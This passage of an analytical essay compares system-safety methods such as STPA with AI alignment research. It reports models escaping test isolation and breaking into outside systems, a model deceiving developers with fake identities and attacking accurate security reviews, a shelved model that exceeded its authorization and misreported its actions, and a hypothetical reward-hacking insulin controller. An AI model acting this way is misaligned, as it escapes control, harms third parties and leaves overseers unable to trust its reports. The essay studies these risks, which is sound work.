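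*From Silos to Systems*, which Rostamzadeh's regular co-authors wrote without her, comes closer to addressing the question. Rismani and colleagues mention the taxonomy and the existential-risk literature in the same paragraph, call the types of harm to expect from AI "a subject of heated debate", and treat all of them as valid. Their analysis of the sepsis warning system lists four losses: the death or injury of an infant, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and a breach of patient privacy. The people involved then have to agree on which to prioritize.

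This would only partly satisfy someone worried about extinction, because a product team and its customers have little reason to make a small chance of global disaster their top priority. That is fine for a hospital choosing a sepsis tool, but much less so for a company training one of the most capable models in the world.

### The case for looking beyond the model

The two kinds of research do differ on where harm comes from. The joint papers treat safety as an emergent property of people, organisations and software, while alignment researchers mostly study the model. But Rismani and colleagues, who take the system-level view, still call safety work on the model alone "important but not sufficient".

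The best argument for their view is that a model can't do anything until people connect it to something. In almost any story about an AI catastrophe, somebody gave the model access to the internet or a laboratory, and somebody else skipped a test or ignored a warning to meet a launch date. Companies know how to change permissions, deadlines and chains of command, but they can't yet reliably determine a large model's aims.

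Some dangers also appear only once people use a product. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects showed that some people developed heart inflammation after vaccination, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

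AI evaluation includes little work of this kind. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Those figures are three years old, but they are consistent with Rismani's study of measures. Testing a model alone can show whether its answers are true, but to judge the risk of misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues would also study whether people believe the false answers and trace how those spread.

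### A model that defeats its controls

The best reply is that a capable model with bad aims may defeat the controls around it. An AI agent might look for gaps in those controls, whereas a fence makes a roof safer partly because the roof can't try to get around it.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI reports a failure of this sort. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that controls can fail to contain a model, but not that the models had bad aims, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for these tests.

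AI models can also target human oversight. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI had already released. The model carried out unauthorized attacks. It created fake identities to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, which are the kind of control a system-level analyst would recommend. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

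Past harm is also a poor guide to unprecedented harm. Reporting side effects works for vaccines because nearly all patients survive and doctors can change the dose. Nobody could learn from human extinction in this way, and the fact that it hasn't happened is weak evidence about systems that did not exist until recently. This is a strong objection to relying on incident reports, but a weaker one to STPA, as long as analysts name the loss at the start.

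### Where a misaligned model fits in STPA

STPA can accommodate both views. In an STPA diagram, anything that gives instructions is a controller, whether a person, an organisation or an algorithm. Each controller has a process model, which represents what it controls, and a control algorithm, which determines what it does. Analysts treat a faulty control algorithm as a standard possible cause of unsafe behaviour, along with missing feedback and a wrong process model.

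Rismani and colleagues analysed an automated insulin system whose controller is software trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. The reward model is the controller's control algorithm, and the dose is the controller's instruction to the pump.

Suppose the sensor reads the patient's blood sugar every 15 minutes, and the designers reward this software whenever a reading falls within the healthy range. The software might learn a pattern of doses that keeps the readings in range while the patient's blood sugar drops dangerously between them. An alignment researcher would call this reward hacking, and an STPA analyst would record the overdose as an unsafe control action caused by the badly chosen reward.

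The way the method works suggests that a powerful agent with unintended aims could go in the same place in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues do not present STPA as an alignment tool, and none of their three cases involved an agentic system. But they cite the view that such systems will be inherently dangerous because nobody can meaningfully control them, and they suggest that mapping what people do and do not control could help to examine these systems.

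Writing "misaligned model" in a diagram does not show how to fix the model, though. Rismani and colleagues note that developers choose the architecture and training data but do not control what the model learns, and sometimes do not understand it. Finding out what it has learned requires looking inside the model, as Rostamzadeh and her co-authors did in the crosscoder study.

Deception is harder still to guard against. In the roofing example, the foreman could guard against a stray message by going to look at the fence, but this would fail if the scaffolder were lying and clever enough to put up something that only looked like a fence. STPA also describes every relationship as control and feedback, which Rismani and colleagues admit leaves out collaboration and social influence. An analyst could therefore miss a model that achieves its goals through persuasion.

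### Teams of aligned agents

The system-level view implies that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this in *Aligning AI Teams*. For each of five models that Anthropic had already trained to behave well, they compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a project manager split the job into eight parts, one for each of eight programmers.

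One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000.

The agents could not do both, so they had to decide how many lives to trade for savings. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 alone costs $108,000, or $1,080 per patient averaged over the whole test set.

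With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. When the job was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. So a developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's ability, or from how the same agents did as a team on a different job.

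Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody takes charge of the whole because everyone is looking after their own part. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for how often agents tested the program, noticed the problem and fixed it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

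This explanation is good but not conclusive. The AI model that identified these behaviours from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. On the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The study still strongly supports the system-level view, since only the organisation changed, not the model. It also suggests that more oversight is not always better. Neither group chats nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Even this only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news job.

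But alignment researchers can also cite the result in support of their work. The teams fell short of the standard set by a single aligned agent, and the agent in charge of safety ran on the same model as the others. If that model had given no weight to missed patients, putting it in charge of safety would have achieved little.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra more directly supports the focus on models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

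Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes by not accurately disclosing its actions.

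The model had no customers yet, so none had suffered sociotechnical harm. Tests of its behaviour still gave OpenAI good reason to stop, and waiting for adverse lived experiences would have been a much worse policy.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold back the model but should not have been the one to decide. Holding back a model costs a company money, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and a competitor with the same test results might have released its model. Jackson's view seems right, because alignment tests protect the public only if the people who receive the results have the authority and incentive to act on them. OpenAI also plans to build later versions on the same base model, so a lot still depends on its internal controls.

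The agents in the team study did badly because they kept to their assigned tasks, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra fell short partly because it went beyond its own. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that agents who take the initiative outside their tasks can also cause harm. The best organisational fix they found was to let one agent change anything in the project. It would be reckless to give that job to a model that exceeds its authority and misreports what it has done, so the fix depends on a well-aligned model. The well-aligned models they tested often did worse in a team without that fix.

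### What counts as safety work

The two sides do not entirely avoid each other's meetings and tools, as they probably would if they rejected each other's methods. Rismani and colleagues presented the interview study at the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In their abstract, they call on machine-learning researchers to strengthen safety-engineering frameworks and assess how well they work. Rostamzadeh and her co-authors evidently thought their work belonged at a meeting on machine-learning safety, though a workshop paper is a small commitment.

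Catastrophic-risk researchers have also taken an interest in systems-safety methods. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is one example. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

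OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The practitioners in the interview study had similar doubts about applying safety engineering to general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes alignment as one of several layers of protection, along with isolated test environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring.

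One disagreement about methods does seem real. Weidinger and colleagues recommend studying how AI systems behave in realistic settings, and think treating them as black boxes can help. Alignment researchers have good reason to object, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Rostamzadeh's crosscoder study, which examined models' internals, is closer to the alignment researchers' position.

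### How other researchers use the papers

The relevant citations do not seem to be arguments against alignment or catastrophic-risk research. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues recommend using the taxonomy, along with other lists, to identify losses at the start of an STPA. Rismani also co-wrote the taxonomy, so this citation is little evidence of its influence on anyone else.

Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Rismani and others in passing, in a sentence on what AI can learn from other fields. Judging by the subject, the paper is probably the interview study. Neither citation is part of an argument against research on catastrophic risk. Two examples are too few to show how often others cite the work to make that argument.

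Srinivasan and colleagues don't cite the taxonomy, Rismani's studies or Leveson, although their findings would fit with all of them. They took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and from work on organisational failures such as the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Alignment researchers can evidently reach a system-level explanation without reading the system-safety literature on AI.

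Some people work on both sides. Rismani co-wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), which appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading venue for the ethics side. Four of her co-authors, Alan Chan, Lauro Langosco, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, also co-wrote *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). Rostamzadeh did not co-write either paper.
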